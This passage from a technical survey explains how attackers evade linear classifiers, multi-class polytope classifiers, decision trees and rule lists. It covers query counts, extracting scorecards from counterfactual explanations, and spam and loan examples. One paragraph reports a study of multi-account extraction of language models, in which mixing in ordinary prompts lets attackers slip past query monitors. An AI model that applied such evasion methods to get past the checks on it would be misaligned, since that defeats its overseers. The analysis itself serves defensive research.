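Nelson and colleagues also found a search order that needs fewer queries. The attacker searches one direction for about √L steps, then tests the other directions at the highest budget the rule still flagged in the first. Either the rule flags all of them and the range shrinks sharply, or one of them passes and the attacker can drop at least one direction. The number of queries then grows with L + √L × D. Every method needs at least D queries, and at least L, in the worst case, so there is limited room for improvement.

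An attacker needs far more queries under an l2 cost than under an l1 cost. The set of inputs within an l1 budget has only two corners per feature, and if the classifier blocks all of them, it blocks everything between them. The set within an l2 budget is a ball, which has no corners, so however many points on its surface the attacker tests, the classifier could still pass an input in the gaps between them. Nelson and colleagues proved that for any fixed accuracy, the number of queries must grow exponentially with the number of features. With 100 features, their formula gives over a million queries for a disguise within twice the minimal cost, and more than 10³⁷ for one within 10% of it.

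An attacker who measures changes by l2 distance can still use the l1 search, but with 100 features the disguise it finds may be up to ten times as far from the original as necessary. With l-infinity distance, it may be up to a hundred times as far.

If the passing region is convex, the cheapest disguise may require changes to several features at once, so testing one feature at a time can miss it. In Nelson and colleagues' method, the attacker collects points on a random walk that starts from the known passing input and stays within the passing region. The attacker then finds the centre of these points and cuts off the part of the region beyond it, where no input within the budget can lie. Each cut very probably removes at least a third of the remaining volume. After enough cuts, the attacker has either found a disguise within the budget or can be almost certain that none exists.

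| Cost function | Queries if the flagged region is convex | Queries if the passing region is convex |
|---|---|---|
| l1 | at most 2DL | about D⁵ |
| l2 | exponential in D for any fixed accuracy | about D⁵ |
| l-infinity | exponential in D to get within less than twice the minimum | about D⁵ |

The figure D⁵ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. It is polynomial, so the result shows that no exponential barrier exists, but with 100 features it comes to ten billion queries, which is too many for a practical attack.

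The exponential bounds apply to the hardest convex regions, so they do not protect linear rules. An attacker who knows that the boundary is flat can measure the weights and use the l2 or l-infinity formula. With more than two labels, line searches are harder to interpret because a line may cross several regions.

### What an explanation gives away

A counterfactual explanation can reveal more than the easiest way past the rule. Otto and colleagues prove that a single explanation reveals the whole boundary of a linear rule if the lender measures changes by l2 distance.

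In the running example, the l2 counterfactual changes the input by (−0.8, 0.8, −1.6, −0.4). This change is perpendicular to the boundary, so it is proportional to the weights. Multiplying it by −2.5 gives (2, −2, 4, 1). The changed input, (4.2, 0.8, 2.4, 3.6), lies on the boundary, so its weighted sum with these weights, 20, is the threshold. The attacker also has to know which side of the boundary the rule flags. They can learn this from one ordinary query, and a refused applicant already knows it.

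An l1 counterfactual for the same input is (0, 0, −2.5, 0). It shows only that feature 3 has a positive weight and that no other weight is larger in size. An l-infinity counterfactual moves every feature by 1.11 and reveals the signs of all the weights but not their sizes. Both leave the weights partly undetermined because the set of inputs within a given l1 or l-infinity distance has corners, and flat boundaries with many different tilts can touch the same corner. An l2 ball is round, so only one flat boundary can touch it at a given point.

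The attacker can find the missing weights by asking more questions. Suppose the attacker raises feature 1 from 5 to 6 and asks for another l1 counterfactual. The new counterfactual lowers feature 3 to 1 instead of 1.5, so one unit of feature 1 counts as much as half a unit of feature 3. Two more questions, about features 2 and 4, complete the rule.

Otto and colleagues prove that p + 1 counterfactuals are enough for l1 or l-infinity distances, where p is the number of features, as long as the first starting point is not on the boundary. This is only an upper limit, although *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes p + 1 as the number required. Two counterfactuals are enough in Otto and colleagues' two-feature example, and the attacker needs four in the four-feature example here.

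A lender may prefer to give robust counterfactuals, which include a safety margin. An ordinary counterfactual puts the applicant exactly on the boundary, where the slightest shortfall leads to another refusal. With an l2 margin of 1, the recommended change in the example grows in length from 2 to 3 and becomes (−1.2, 1.2, −2.4, −0.6), which is still proportional to the weights.

To find the threshold, the attacker has to correct for the margin, which requires knowing its size and the label of the original input. Otto and colleagues therefore count one ordinary query for every robust counterfactual, which makes one of each for l2 and p + 1 of each for l1 and l-infinity. They regard the need for these ordinary queries as an added layer of privacy, but it adds little protection because a service that explains a decision normally states the decision too.

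The proofs assume that the lender computes each counterfactual exactly and that every feature can change to any value. Real lenders often use approximate methods, and an applicant's age can't go down. Approximate counterfactuals still reveal a lot about the model. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 attacks that use explanations, describes an experiment by Aïvodji and colleagues on a standard income dataset. With 1,000 queries and only rough knowledge of the data, the attackers trained a copy that agreed with the original on about 93% of inputs. Giving applicants several different counterfactuals to choose from made copying easier. The same attacks work on other models, and *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) uses counterfactuals to extract decision trees.

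Other explanations differ widely in how much they reveal. A gradient explanation shows how the score responds to a small change in each feature. For a linear rule, these responses are the weights themselves, so one explanation is enough to learn them, as Oksuz and colleagues note. LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model around one input, reveals much less than it seems to. It reports which features mattered but divides each into bins, such as "income between 30,000 and 45,000".

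Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CUTPURSE*, tested which parts of these explanations help someone copy a classifier, using six datasets and five types of model. Feature rankings gave no consistent advantage, but the bin edges raised agreement with the original classifier by up to 41 percentage points. By default, though, LIME sets these edges at the quartiles of its background data, and attackers can calculate similar ones from their own data.

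Magara and colleagues then built an attack that uses no explanations. On continuous features, it beat an earlier attack by 7 points when that attack had access to the explanations, and by 16.3 points when that attack lacked the bin edges. Withholding the edges therefore protects little, at least when the attacker has similar data, knows the type of model and receives probabilities along with the labels. Withholding an l2 counterfactual from a linear rule's applicants protects more, because the counterfactual reveals the rule's weights.

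### What secrecy still buys

Secrecy can be a strong defence for a classifier with no regular shape. Lowd and Meek describe a classifier on yes/no features that passes only two inputs, one closer than the other to what the attacker wants to send. An attacker who knows only the farther one can find the closer one only by luck or by trying exponentially many combinations. Readable rules are rarely this irregular. If a rule flags only inputs that meet every condition on a list, the attacker can find the listed conditions by flipping each feature of a flagged input in turn, using one query per feature.

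Keeping a linear rule secret forces the attacker to query it, so the value of secrecy depends on how many queries they need and how hard each one is to make. For a scorecard with ten continuous features and the same starting range and accuracy as before, a multi-line search takes at most 200 queries. With exact l1 counterfactuals the attacker needs at most 11, and with an exact l2 counterfactual only one. If a bank accepts one application per person per month, the multi-line search could take a single applicant more than 16 years, while the search with l1 counterfactuals would take less than a year.

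Per-person query limits also fail when people cooperate. Oksuz and colleagues point out that an attacker can spread queries over many identities, and that extracting a model through a few counterfactuals can look like legitimate use. Ten or eleven refused applicants who compared exact l1 explanations could normally work out the ten-feature scorecard without submitting anything unusual. False identities are easy to set up for email accounts but much harder for loans that require proof of identity, so a query limit protects a bank better than it protects a spam filter.

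Attackers can learn something even if they can't choose any queries. Otto and colleagues show how to work out, from an arbitrary set of past decisions, which other inputs must get the same label under every linear rule that fits those decisions. Suppose a lender refused someone with a debt of 60 and no missed payments, and approved someone with a debt of 40 and one missed payment. Then a linear rule that fits both decisions must also approve someone with a debt of 20 and two missed payments. The approved applicant is halfway between the other two, so a linear rule that refused both of them would have to refuse the approved applicant as well.

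Hiding the features may be more useful than hiding the weights, though the evidence from spam is mixed. Simulated spammers who knew only 1,000 of the 290,000 features needed just a few more words than those who knew them all, and far fewer queries. But the failed runs show that an attack can fail when the decisive features are outside the attacker's reach. Nelson and colleagues add that each query has to be a real object, such as an email, so probing is harder when chosen feature values are difficult to produce. They also mention noisy answers as an obstacle, which is the idea behind randomised classifiers. A lender can't hide its features very well, since applicants fill in the form.

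The owner can also watch for probing, which is easy to spot in the searches described here because the attacker keeps submitting variations of one input. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that centring the search on the preferred input makes the attacker's intentions easier to infer, and they did not try to make the search covert. According to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025), detectors such as PRADA, which looks for abnormal patterns in consecutive queries, are good at catching large numbers of structured queries but may fail against attackers who imitate ordinary users.

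The most detailed recent evidence comes from language models, where attackers use many accounts to collect a model's answers and train a copy on them. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) inserted simulated campaigns of 50 accounts into real chat traffic. Monitors that checked accounts individually caught almost none of them. A monitor that looked for groups of accounts with similar queries caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2% of weeks. When the attackers mixed in ordinary prompts, the best detector caught them in 50% to 96% of weeks. When the attackers' accounts made up 2.5% or less of the total, no detector was both reliable and sensitive.

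Those campaigns sent about 1,640 queries a week. An attack on a short scorecard needs far fewer, so a monitor has less evidence for detecting it. Innocent users can also look like attackers. In Khilar's tests, groups that were only running a benchmark set off the alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as real copying did. A borrower who enters several loan amounts to see which one the bank will approve is also doing a line search.

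## What changes when a classifier divides the space into polytopes?

A linear classifier with two labels has one flat boundary, and the attacker only has to cross it. With more labels, there is a boundary for each pair, and the change the attacker must make to the input depends on whether the goal is to lose the current label or to get a particular new one. The smallest change that loses the current label can be calculated with a few divisions. The smallest change that gets a chosen label depends on several boundaries at once and can be much larger.

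Each label has a linear score, and the label with the highest score wins:

> score of label k = wₖ · x + bₖ

Here wₖ is the list of weights for label k and bₖ is a constant. Label k wins wherever its score is at least as high as that of every other label j:

> (wₖ − wⱼ) · x + (bₖ − bⱼ) ≥ 0

Each of these inequalities describes a half-space. With K labels, label k has K − 1 of them, and their overlap is a polytope. The K polytopes together fill the space and meet only at their borders. *Evasion Attack of Multi-Class Linear Classifiers* (Xiao, Stibor and Eckert, 2012) also includes limits on the features. If each of D features has a lowest and a highest value, these limits add 2D half-spaces, so a region has at most K + 2D − 1 sides.

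Many classifiers use softmax to convert the scores into probabilities. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2023) points out that softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the regions remain convex. The last layer of a neural network often works this way too, but its regions are polytopes in the space of the values it receives from earlier layers, not in the space of the raw input.

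A linear classifier gives each label a single polytope, whereas a decision tree can give one label many boxes, one per leaf. Some rule lists, like linear classifiers, have one polytope per label. In *Polynomial-Time Robust Multiclass Linear Classification under Gaussian Marginals*, Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and Ma (2026) consider a list that assigns label 1 if feature 1 is positive, otherwise label 2 if feature 2 is positive, and so on. Linear scores can approximate this list if each feature's weight is many times larger than the next one's. With ten labels and a factor of 100 between neighbouring weights, the first weight is 10¹⁸ times the last. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that any close approximation needs weights that grow exponentially with the number of labels.

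### Leaving a region and entering one

Suppose an email service sorts messages into A (spam), B (promotions) and C (personal mail). It counts words from two groups, x₁ and x₂, and computes three scores:

> A = 0
>
> B = 2x₁ − 2
>
> C = x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 2

A message with no words from either group scores 0 for A and −2 for both B and C, so it goes to spam. To keep the geometry simple, assume that the spammer can add fractions of a word and that ties go to the label the spammer wants.

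If the spammer will accept any folder except spam, the smallest change needed is the distance to the nearest rival label. The l1 distance to each rival is A's lead over it divided by the largest weight difference between the two, which gives 2/2 = 1 for B and 2/1 = 2 for C. The smallest change is therefore to raise x₁ by 1.

This minimum is exact because any change that takes the message out of A must close A's lead over some rival, which requires a change at least as large as that rival's distance. If a third label ends up with the highest score, the message has still left A. *DeepFool* (2015), an attack on neural networks, starts from the l2 version of this calculation. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) compares the lead to a distance and the size of the weight difference to a speed. In this example, A has the same lead over B and C, but the weight difference is twice as large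 for B, so the boundary with B is half as far away.

Now suppose the spammer wants the message to arrive as personal mail. The boundary between A and C suggests a cost of 2, from raising x₁ by 2. But at that point C scores 0 and B scores 2, so the message goes to promotions. Adding more words from the first group makes things worse, since each one raises B by 2 and C by only 1. The message has to meet two conditions at once:

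> C at least as high as A: x₁ + 0.5x₂ ≥ 2
>
> C at least as high as B: −x₁ + 0.5x₂ ≥ 0

The minimum-cost solution is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, with a cost of 3. No solution has a lower cost, because adding 1.5 times the first inequality to 0.5 times the second gives x₁ + x₂ ≥ 3 for every message in C. Both features have to change to reach this minimum. Raising x₂ alone has a cost of 4, and changing x₁ alone never gets the message into C.

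| Cost function | Cost of leaving A | Distance to the A–C boundary | Cost of entering C |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| l2 | 1 | 1.79 | 2.24 |
| l-infinity | 1 | 1.33 | 2 |

The point (1, 2), the corner where the three regions meet, is the best disguise under all three distances. The A–C line continues past this corner, but the classifier labels both sides of it B there, so that part of the line is not a boundary. Diakonikolas and colleagues need the same distinction to learn these classifiers from data, and they measure how much of the data's probability lies on the border where two labels actually meet.

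The email service can therefore certify that no change with an l1 size below 1 gets this message out of spam, and that no change below 3 gets it into personal mail. If misfiled promotions do little harm, the second figure is the relevant one.

An attacker may also need to reach a particular region because several other labels are equally useless to them. Suppose a lender's classifier has two labels for refusal, A and B, and one for approval, C. An applicant in A gains nothing by moving to B, so their true cost is that of reaching C, which is 3, rather than the cost of 1 for reaching B. The union of A and B is not convex in this example.

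Attackers who rely on queries face a similar asymmetry. Under an l1 cost, the methods of Nelson and colleagues need far fewer queries to get out of a convex region than to get into one.

### Calculating the cost of a chosen label

An attacker who knows the classifier's weights can use standard methods to find the smallest change that gives an input a chosen label. Artelt and Hammer (2019) show in *On the computation of counterfactual explanations* that this problem is a linear program for a weighted l1 distance and a convex quadratic program for an l2 distance. A linear program minimises a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities. The l1 distance contains absolute values, but writing each feature's change as a rise minus a fall, both at least zero, removes them. The distance is then a weighted sum of the rises and falls. The quadratic program has the same inequalities but minimises the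 squared length of the change. As with two labels, yes/no features can make the exact calculation much harder.

Linear programming theory also gives an upper bound on how many features the attacker has to change. If a linear program has a best solution, it has one at a corner of the set of allowed solutions. When feature values have no limits, at most K − 1 features change at such a corner, one for each rival label. One feature is therefore enough with two labels, as Lowd and Meek found, and 19 are enough with 20 labels, however many words the classifier counts. Limits on the feature values can raise these numbers.

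A chosen label may also be impossible to reach. Suppose the email service adds a fourth folder with the score x₁ − 1.5. The average of the scores for A and B is x₁ − 1, so at least one of those scores is always higher than the new one, and no message ever goes into the fourth folder. The linear program for that folder then has no solution. This can't happen if the features have no limits and the labels' weight lists are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, because the attacker can then set each score separately.

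Large problems of this kind take very little time. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2023), in *Inverse classification with logistic and softmax classifiers*, look for an input that minimises

> (λ/2) × (l2 distance from the original)² − ln(probability of the chosen label)

A smaller λ gives a higher probability for the chosen label but a larger change to the input. The optimization uses Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the objective function as well as its slope. Each step normally requires solving a system of D equations for D features, but this approach needs only K equations for K labels. The tests included news stories with 47,236 word features and 51 topics, and images described by 131,072 neural-network features and 16 labels. In most tests, the target was the label the classifier considered least likely. The method took about ten steps and between 1 and 100 milliseconds.

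The solutions usually gave the chosen label a probability above 0.95, so they lie well inside its region, whereas the smallest change that produces that label ends on the border. Attackers can vary λ to compare altered inputs at different distances. Solving for 100 values of λ took about 1.5 seconds on the largest datasets.

In the email example, entering C takes a change three times as large as leaving A does, partly because B and C have similar weights, so raising x₁ raises both scores. If all the weight vectors have the same length and are at right angles to each other, however, an l2 attacker can raise the chosen score without affecting the others. The change needed to reach the chosen label is then at most √2 (about 1.41) times the distance to the boundary between the current label and the chosen one.

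In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) attacked neural networks trained to classify the same kinds of images at several resolutions. Targeted attacks, which force a chosen label, also needed only slightly larger l2 changes than untargeted ones, and the difference shrank as the number of pixels grew. The cause is still unclear. Their theoretical explanation relies on each class being spread fairly smoothly over the space of possible images, but they found that real classes occupy a tiny part of that space, and that this part shrinks as resolution rises.

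### Searching for every label at once

Xiao and colleagues asked what an attacker can do without knowing the weights. Unlike Lowd and Meek's attacker, theirs starts with only the preferred input. It uses membership queries to look for a modified version of that input for every other label, keeping the weighted l1 cost of the changes low. Their example is an advertiser of medicines who would rather have spam filed under "lifestyle" than under "politics", because it attracts more customers there.

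*Evading Linear and Polytope-Partitioned Classifiers* first proves that the closest input to the original with a given target label always lies on the boundary of that label's region. From any point strictly inside the region, the attacker could move slightly back towards the original input and keep the target label while changing the input less. The attacker therefore only has to search for boundaries.

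The second theorem states that one of the smallest total changes that leave the current region alters only one feature, provided that a unit of change counts equally for every feature and the region lies inside the feature limits without touching them.

The costs do not need to be equal. Nelson and colleagues had already proved in 2010 that changing one feature is enough to leave a convex region under any weighted l1 cost. For linear classifiers, this also follows from the division formula.

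The condition about limits addresses a real problem, since a feature may reach its limit before the input reaches the border. But the condition can never hold if the weight lists are linearly independent, as the paper assumes. With two features, a region that touches none of the limits needs at least three borders with other labels, like a triangle, so the classifier needs at least four labels, each with its own weight list. At most two lists of two weights can be linearly independent. In general, with D features, the condition requires at least D + 2 labels, while linear independence allows at most D.

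The attacker only needs the best single feature to be able to move far enough before it reaches its limit. Changing that feature alone then has the lowest cost of any change, because limits can only raise the minimum cost.

Changing one feature is not always enough to enter a chosen region, so the algorithm combines several one-feature searches. In the first round, it starts from the preferred input, searches along each feature in both directions, and records the lowest-cost disguise it finds for each label. In later rounds, it starts from those disguises and searches along the other features. It skips any part of a line where the cost would exceed the highest cost among the recorded disguises.

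In the email example, suppose both features range from 0 to 8. The first round finds B by raising x₁ to 1 and C by raising x₂ to 4. The second round starts from both of these points. From the point in B, it raises x₂ and enters C at about (1, 2). This lowers the recorded cost of C from 4 to about 3, the true minimum.

Each line search is a binary search adapted to several labels. For example, the line x₂ = 3 between x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 2 has one end in A and the other in B. The midpoint is in C, so the algorithm searches both halves and finds borders at x₁ = 0.5 and x₁ = 1.5. If the midpoint had been in A, the algorithm would have searched only the half ending in B, because the regions are convex and everything between two points in A is also in A.

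Xiao and colleagues give the algorithm's running time as proportional to

> (U − L)/ε × D × K × I

where U and L are the highest and lowest feature values, ε is the precision and I is the number of rounds. The first factor is very pessimistic. A line crosses each convex region at most once, so it meets at most K − 1 borders, and each takes about log₂((U − L)/ε) halvings to find. In one of their experiments, the range was 200,000 and the precision was 1. The formula allows for 200,000 steps per line, but 18 halvings per border are enough.

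No theorem guarantees that the search finds a good disguise for every label, or any disguise at all. Suppose two features can each rise by at most 2, and another label requires a combined rise of 3. The attacker can reach that label by raising both features, but the first round changes only one feature at a time and finds nothing, so the later rounds have no new starting point.

### Newsgroups and faces

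Xiao and colleagues tested the search on two classifiers in 2012. They used the true weights to compute the minimum cost for each label and compared it with the cost of the disguise the search found.

| | Newsgroup messages | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 7,505 documents | 210 images |
| Labels | 20 newsgroups | 10 people |
| Features | 61,188 word counts | 100 principal components |
| Range of each feature | 0 to 100 | −100,000 to 100,000 |
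| Maximum number of queries | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Average excess over minimum cost | 79% | 51% |

In the first experiment, the attacker started with an advertisement from the newsgroup "misc.forsale" and tried to get it classified under each of the other 19 topics by adding or removing as few words as possible. On average, the disguises took 79% more word changes than the minimum. Lowd and Meek's simulated spammers came much closer to the minimum, but they also had a legitimate message to start from, needed only one other label, and usually made more queries.

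The limit of 10,000 queries makes the result hard to interpret. The algorithm needs at least one query per feature to see whether changing that feature can alter the label. With 61,188 words, it would run out of queries before trying a sixth of them. Xiao and colleagues don't explain how they applied the limit, but if they ran the algorithm exactly as printed, it never finished the first round, and each disguise changed the count of only one word. The 79% therefore measures what an attacker can do with few queries, not how well the search works when it runs to the end.

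Part of the excess may also come from rounding. An ordinary linear program can change a word count by a fraction, which is impossible in a real document. If Xiao and colleagues allowed fractions when they computed the minimum, they compared the attacker with an optimum that no real document can reach.

The second experiment used photographs of ten Japanese women, each showing seven facial expressions. The attacker tried to get one woman's face classified as each of the other nine. The classifier represented each face by 100 principal components, which are weighted combinations of all the pixels. This time the attacker had enough queries to complete the first round, which takes roughly 3,500 if each search in either direction meets one border. Completing the round may be one reason the average excess was lower, at 51%, although the two datasets differ in many other ways.

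Xiao and colleagues observe that many of the altered faces still look like the original woman to a human viewer. They show the images but did not test whether other people agree. The attacker also changed the components directly, and each component affects the whole picture. Someone trying to fool a camera would have to produce the same changes with make-up or lighting, which may not be possible.

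### How many regions does a random line cross?

Xiao and colleagues also proposed a way to measure how vulnerable a classifier is to this kind of search. They take the average number of regions that a random line crosses, on the grounds that a line through fewer regions tells the attacker less. If all features range from 0 to 1, they put this average between two bounds:

> 1 < average < 1 + √2 × (K − 1)/(2D)

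The upper bound is wrong. A classifier with the scores x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 and x₂ cuts the unit square in half with a vertical line and meets all the assumptions of the theorem. For two labels and two features, the upper bound is about 1.35, but the true average in this example is 1.5.

By a classic result in geometry, if random lines have no preferred position or direction, the average number of times they cross a border is proportional to its length. The square's perimeter has a length of 4, and every line that passes through the square crosses it twice, or half a crossing per unit of length. The vertical cut has a length of 1, so half the lines cross it. Those lines pass through two regions and the rest pass through one, which gives an average of 1.5 regions per line.

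The proof contains two mistakes. It counts each crossing of the square's perimeter as a separate line, but a line through the square crosses the perimeter twice, so the proof overestimates the number of lines through the square by a factor of two. It also treats the number of crossings as the number of regions, although a line through one region crosses its border twice, on entering and leaving. For the cut square, the proof's formula divides the total length of all borders, 5, by the perimeter, 4, and gives 1.25. The correct average number of crossings per line is twice that, 2.5, and the average number of regions is one less, 1.5.

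With D features, the correct average is 1 + S/D, where S is the total area of the borders between labels inside the cube. If there are only two labels, the border is a single flat slice through the cube. The mathematician Keith Ball proved in 1986 that such a slice has an area of at most √2, so the average is at most 1 + √2/D. A diagonal cut through the square reaches this bound, at about 1.71. For more labels, Xiao and colleagues multiply √2 by K − 1, but as many as K(K − 1)/2 pairs of labels could share a border. Counting every pair gives a safe upper bound:

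> average ≤ 1 + √2 × K(K − 1)/(2D)

As a defence, Xiao and colleagues suggest training a classifier to keep both this average and its error rate low. The corrected formula supports part of the idea, since random lines cross fewer regions when the border area is smaller. But this gives little protection against the attack. With 20 labels and 61,188 features, even the safe bound is below 1.005, so random lines hardly ever cross a border. The newsgroup classifier's average was already almost as low as possible, and the attacker still found disguises for all 19 other topics.

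The attacker's lines run through a chosen input, parallel to the feature axes, and can cover a feature's whole range. By contrast, most random lines only clip the edge of a cube with so many dimensions, and the average length inside the cube is about half a percent of the length of one side.

The average also doesn't depend on how far inputs are from the borders. If the vertical cut in the square moves from 0.5 to 0.9, the average is still 1.5. But an input at x₁ = 0.45 is now nine times as far from the border, so evasion requires a change nine times as large.

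## How are decision trees, rule lists and ensembles evaded?

An attacker who can read a decision tree can evade it by measuring the distance from the input to each leaf with the wanted label, then changing the input to reach the nearest one. A short rule list is almost as easy to evade. An ensemble sums the outputs of many trees or takes their majority vote, and finding the smallest change that evades it is NP-hard, although optimisation software often finds it within minutes.

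### Every leaf is a box

Each test on the path to a leaf of a decision tree compares one feature with a threshold. Together, the tests limit the range of the features they involve and leave the other features unrestricted. The inputs that reach the leaf therefore fill a box, a polytope whose sides are parallel to the feature axes.

For a leaf that accepts values of feature i from lᵢ to uᵢ, the change that feature i needs is

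> dᵢ = lᵢ − xᵢ if xᵢ is below lᵢ
>
> dᵢ = xᵢ − uᵢ if xᵢ is above uᵢ
>
> dᵢ = 0 if xᵢ is already between them

The l1, l2 and l-infinity distances to the box follow from these changes. If some features are harder to change than others, the attacker first multiplies each change by a weight that reflects the difficulty. The same point in the box is nearest under all three distances, because a larger change to one feature can't make up for a smaller change to another. A linear boundary allows that trade-off, so the best change depends on which distance is used.

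Suppose a tree flags an input if x₁ is above 3 and x₂ is above 1, and the attacker wants to use the input (5, 4).

| Leaf | Label | Change needed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ at most 3 | pass | lower x₁ by 2 | 2 |
| x₁ above 3, x₂ at most 1 | pass | lower x₂ by 3 | 3 |
| x₁ above 3, x₂ above 1 | flag | none | 0 |

The lowest-cost evasion costs 2 and changes one feature. If lowering x₁ cost 2 per unit and lowering x₂ cost 1, reaching the first leaf would cost 4 and reaching the second would cost 3, so the attacker would lower x₂ instead.

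This search is exact because every input belongs to some leaf. It is also fast, since a tree with 16 leaves and four tests on each path takes at most 64 comparisons. Limits on the attacker are easy to include. If reaching a leaf requires lowering a feature that the attacker can only raise, the attacker rules out that leaf. If no passing leaf remains, evasion is impossible.

Yes/no features make the search even simpler. The number of flips needed to reach a leaf is the number of tests on its path that the input would fail. If some flips are harder to make than others, the attacker adds up their difficulty scores instead. Unequal scores led to a knapsack problem against a linear rule because the attacker could choose which flips to combine, whereas the path to a leaf determines which flips are needed.

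A tree's output can change only if a feature crosses a threshold. An l-infinity attacker can evade a linear rule by moving every feature slightly, since the small effects add up, but to evade a tree, the same attacker must move at least one feature across a threshold.

### Breaking one condition or all of them

The tree above joins its two conditions with AND, so the attacker needs to make only one of them false. If the rule flagged an input when x₁ is above 3 OR x₂ is above 1, the attacker would have to make both false.

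| Cost function | Flag uses AND | Flag uses OR |
|---|---|---|
| l1 | 2 | 5 |
| l2 | 2 | 3.61 |
| l-infinity | 2 | 3 |

An attacker evades the AND rule by leaving the single box of inputs it flags, and the OR rule by entering the single box of inputs it passes. The OR rule is harder to evade, but it flags many more inputs, including every input that the AND rule flags. A lender who changed AND to OR for security would refuse more good borrowers.

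The same holds if each condition is a linear rule with several features. To escape an AND flag, an attacker then has to move only the smallest of the separate distances, as when leaving a label's region. To escape an OR flag, the attacker has to move at least the largest of them, as when entering a chosen region.

A box-shaped passing region also helps an attacker who can't see the rule. Suppose the attacker knows that the OR rule passes (1, 0.5). They run a binary search on x₁ between 1 and the preferred value of 5, and find that the label changes at 3. They then search x₂ between 0.5 and 4 and find the limit at 1. This gives (3, 1), the closest passing point to (5, 4) under all three distances. If the passing region is a single box, one such search per feature is always enough. With 100 features and ten halvings per search, that is about 1,000 queries, compared with the ten billion or so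 that Nelson and colleagues' method may need when the passing region is convex but otherwise unknown.

In *On the hardness of evading combinations of linear classifiers*, Stevens and Lowd (2013) studied queries against unions and intersections of half-spaces, the regions formed by joining linear conditions with OR and AND. Lowd summarises the result as showing that non-linear classifiers can also be vulnerable to the kind of attack he and Meek designed for linear ones. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* reports that Stevens and Lowd also proved that evading such combinations is NP-hard.

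A small example with yes/no features shows how both can be true. Four features have the weights (1, 6, 2, 5), and the rule flags any input whose weighted sum is above or below 7. Only two of the 16 possible inputs pass: (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Suppose an attacker prefers (0, 0, 1, 0) and knows only the first passing input, which is three flips away, while the second is one flip away. The search that Lowd and Meek proposed for linear rules tries to undo changes or replace two changes with one. Here, every such step leads to a flagged input, so the attacker stays at three flips and the guarantee of at most twice the minimum fails. With more features, the second passing input of such a rule can be any of exponentially many combinations, and each failed query rules out only one.

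The rule is much easier to evade if its conditions use separate features and the attacker knows which features belong to each condition. Under an OR rule, the attacker can hold the features of all the other conditions at values known to pass, so the label depends on one linear condition. Lowd and Meek's search then works on each condition's features in turn, with its usual guarantee.

### Rule lists and the rules above

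Because the first rule that applies settles the label, the earlier rules in a list carve pieces out of the later ones. Take this list for emails:

> If the sender is in the recipient's contacts, pass.
>
> Otherwise, if the email has a link and mentions a payment, flag.
>
> Otherwise, if it has an attachment, flag.
>
> Otherwise, pass.

The third rule's condition is a single box, but the rule applies only to emails from unknown senders that don't both contain a link and mention a payment. That leaves two boxes, one for emails with no link and another for emails with a link but no mention of a payment.

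Suppose a scammer's email has a link, a request for payment and an attachment. Removing the link gets it past the second rule, but the third rule then flags it for the attachment, so the scammer has to make two changes and remove both. Sending the email from the account of someone in the recipient's contacts takes only one change, because the first rule passes the email before the others apply. An attacker can therefore look for a passing rule above or below the one that flags the email.

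In a rule list, k earlier rules with l conditions each can split the next rule's region into as many as l^k boxes, because an input can avoid each earlier rule by failing any one of its conditions. If every rule flags inputs and has three conditions, and the default is to pass, then finding any passing input is the 3-SAT problem, which is NP-complete. Readable lists are usually too short for this complexity to protect them.

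Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, proved that a few flips are enough to cause many errors. Their theorem is about rule lists with yes/no features in which every rule gives the label that most of its own training examples have. The first rule passes its inputs, and no rule has more than l conditions. Let I be the position of the first rule that flags, and suppose that at least one possible input reaches it. If an attacker may change up to l + I − 1 features of every example, the error rate rises by at least

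> (n₊ − n̄₊)/n

where n is the number of examples, n₊ is the number that should be flagged, and n̄₊ is the number of those that the passing rules before rule I catch. If every rule tests a single feature, one flip per example is enough, wherever rule I stands.

The proof shows that the attacker can make the list misclassify every example that reaches rule I. If an example should be flagged, the attacker flips at most l features so that it meets the first rule, which passes it. If it should pass, the attacker flips up to l features so that it meets rule I, then at most one more for each of the I − 1 earlier rules so that none of them applies. Since each rule had the majority label, the list originally classified at least as many examples correctly as there were examples that should have been flagged, and it now misclassifies all of them.

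The main text of the paper prints the bound as (n − n̄₊)/n, without the plus sign on the first n. The appendix states and proves the version given here, and the printed one can't be right. Consider the list "if A, pass; otherwise, if B, flag; otherwise, pass" and 100 examples:

- 50 legitimate ones with A only
- 40 fraudulent ones with B only
- 10 legitimate ones with neither

An attacker who flips one feature per example can cause at most 50 of the 100 examples to be misclassified, because the 50 legitimate examples with A pass whichever feature the attacker flips. The printed bound implies instead that one flip per example can make all 100 wrong. The appendix guarantees at least 40, which is consistent with the limit of 50.

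Hsu and colleagues conclude that a rule list can have a low error rate under attack only if few examples should be flagged. That can be misleading in fraud detection. If 1% of applications are fraudulent and the list catches all of them, an attack that gets them all through raises the error rate by only one percentage point. An attacker who only wants to pass also needs fewer flips, l instead of l + I − 1.

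The theorem assumes that the attacker can flip every feature. If the first rule passes people over a certain age, a younger applicant can't satisfy it without a false document.

### One flip against a short decision tree

Hsu and colleagues also tested how many people a short decision tree misclassifies after one flip each. They used three datasets:

| Dataset | People | What the tree predicts |
|---|---|---|
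| COMPAS | 7,207 | arrest within two years of release |
| Credit default | 29,987 | default on credit card debt |
| FICO | 9,872 | default on a loan |

All features were first converted to yes/no questions. The program TreeFARMS then listed the Rashomon set, which contains all trees whose score is close to the best, here within 0.01. The score combined the error rate with a penalty of 0.01 per leaf, and the trees had at most four levels of tests. The attack could flip one feature per person and treated each tree separately.

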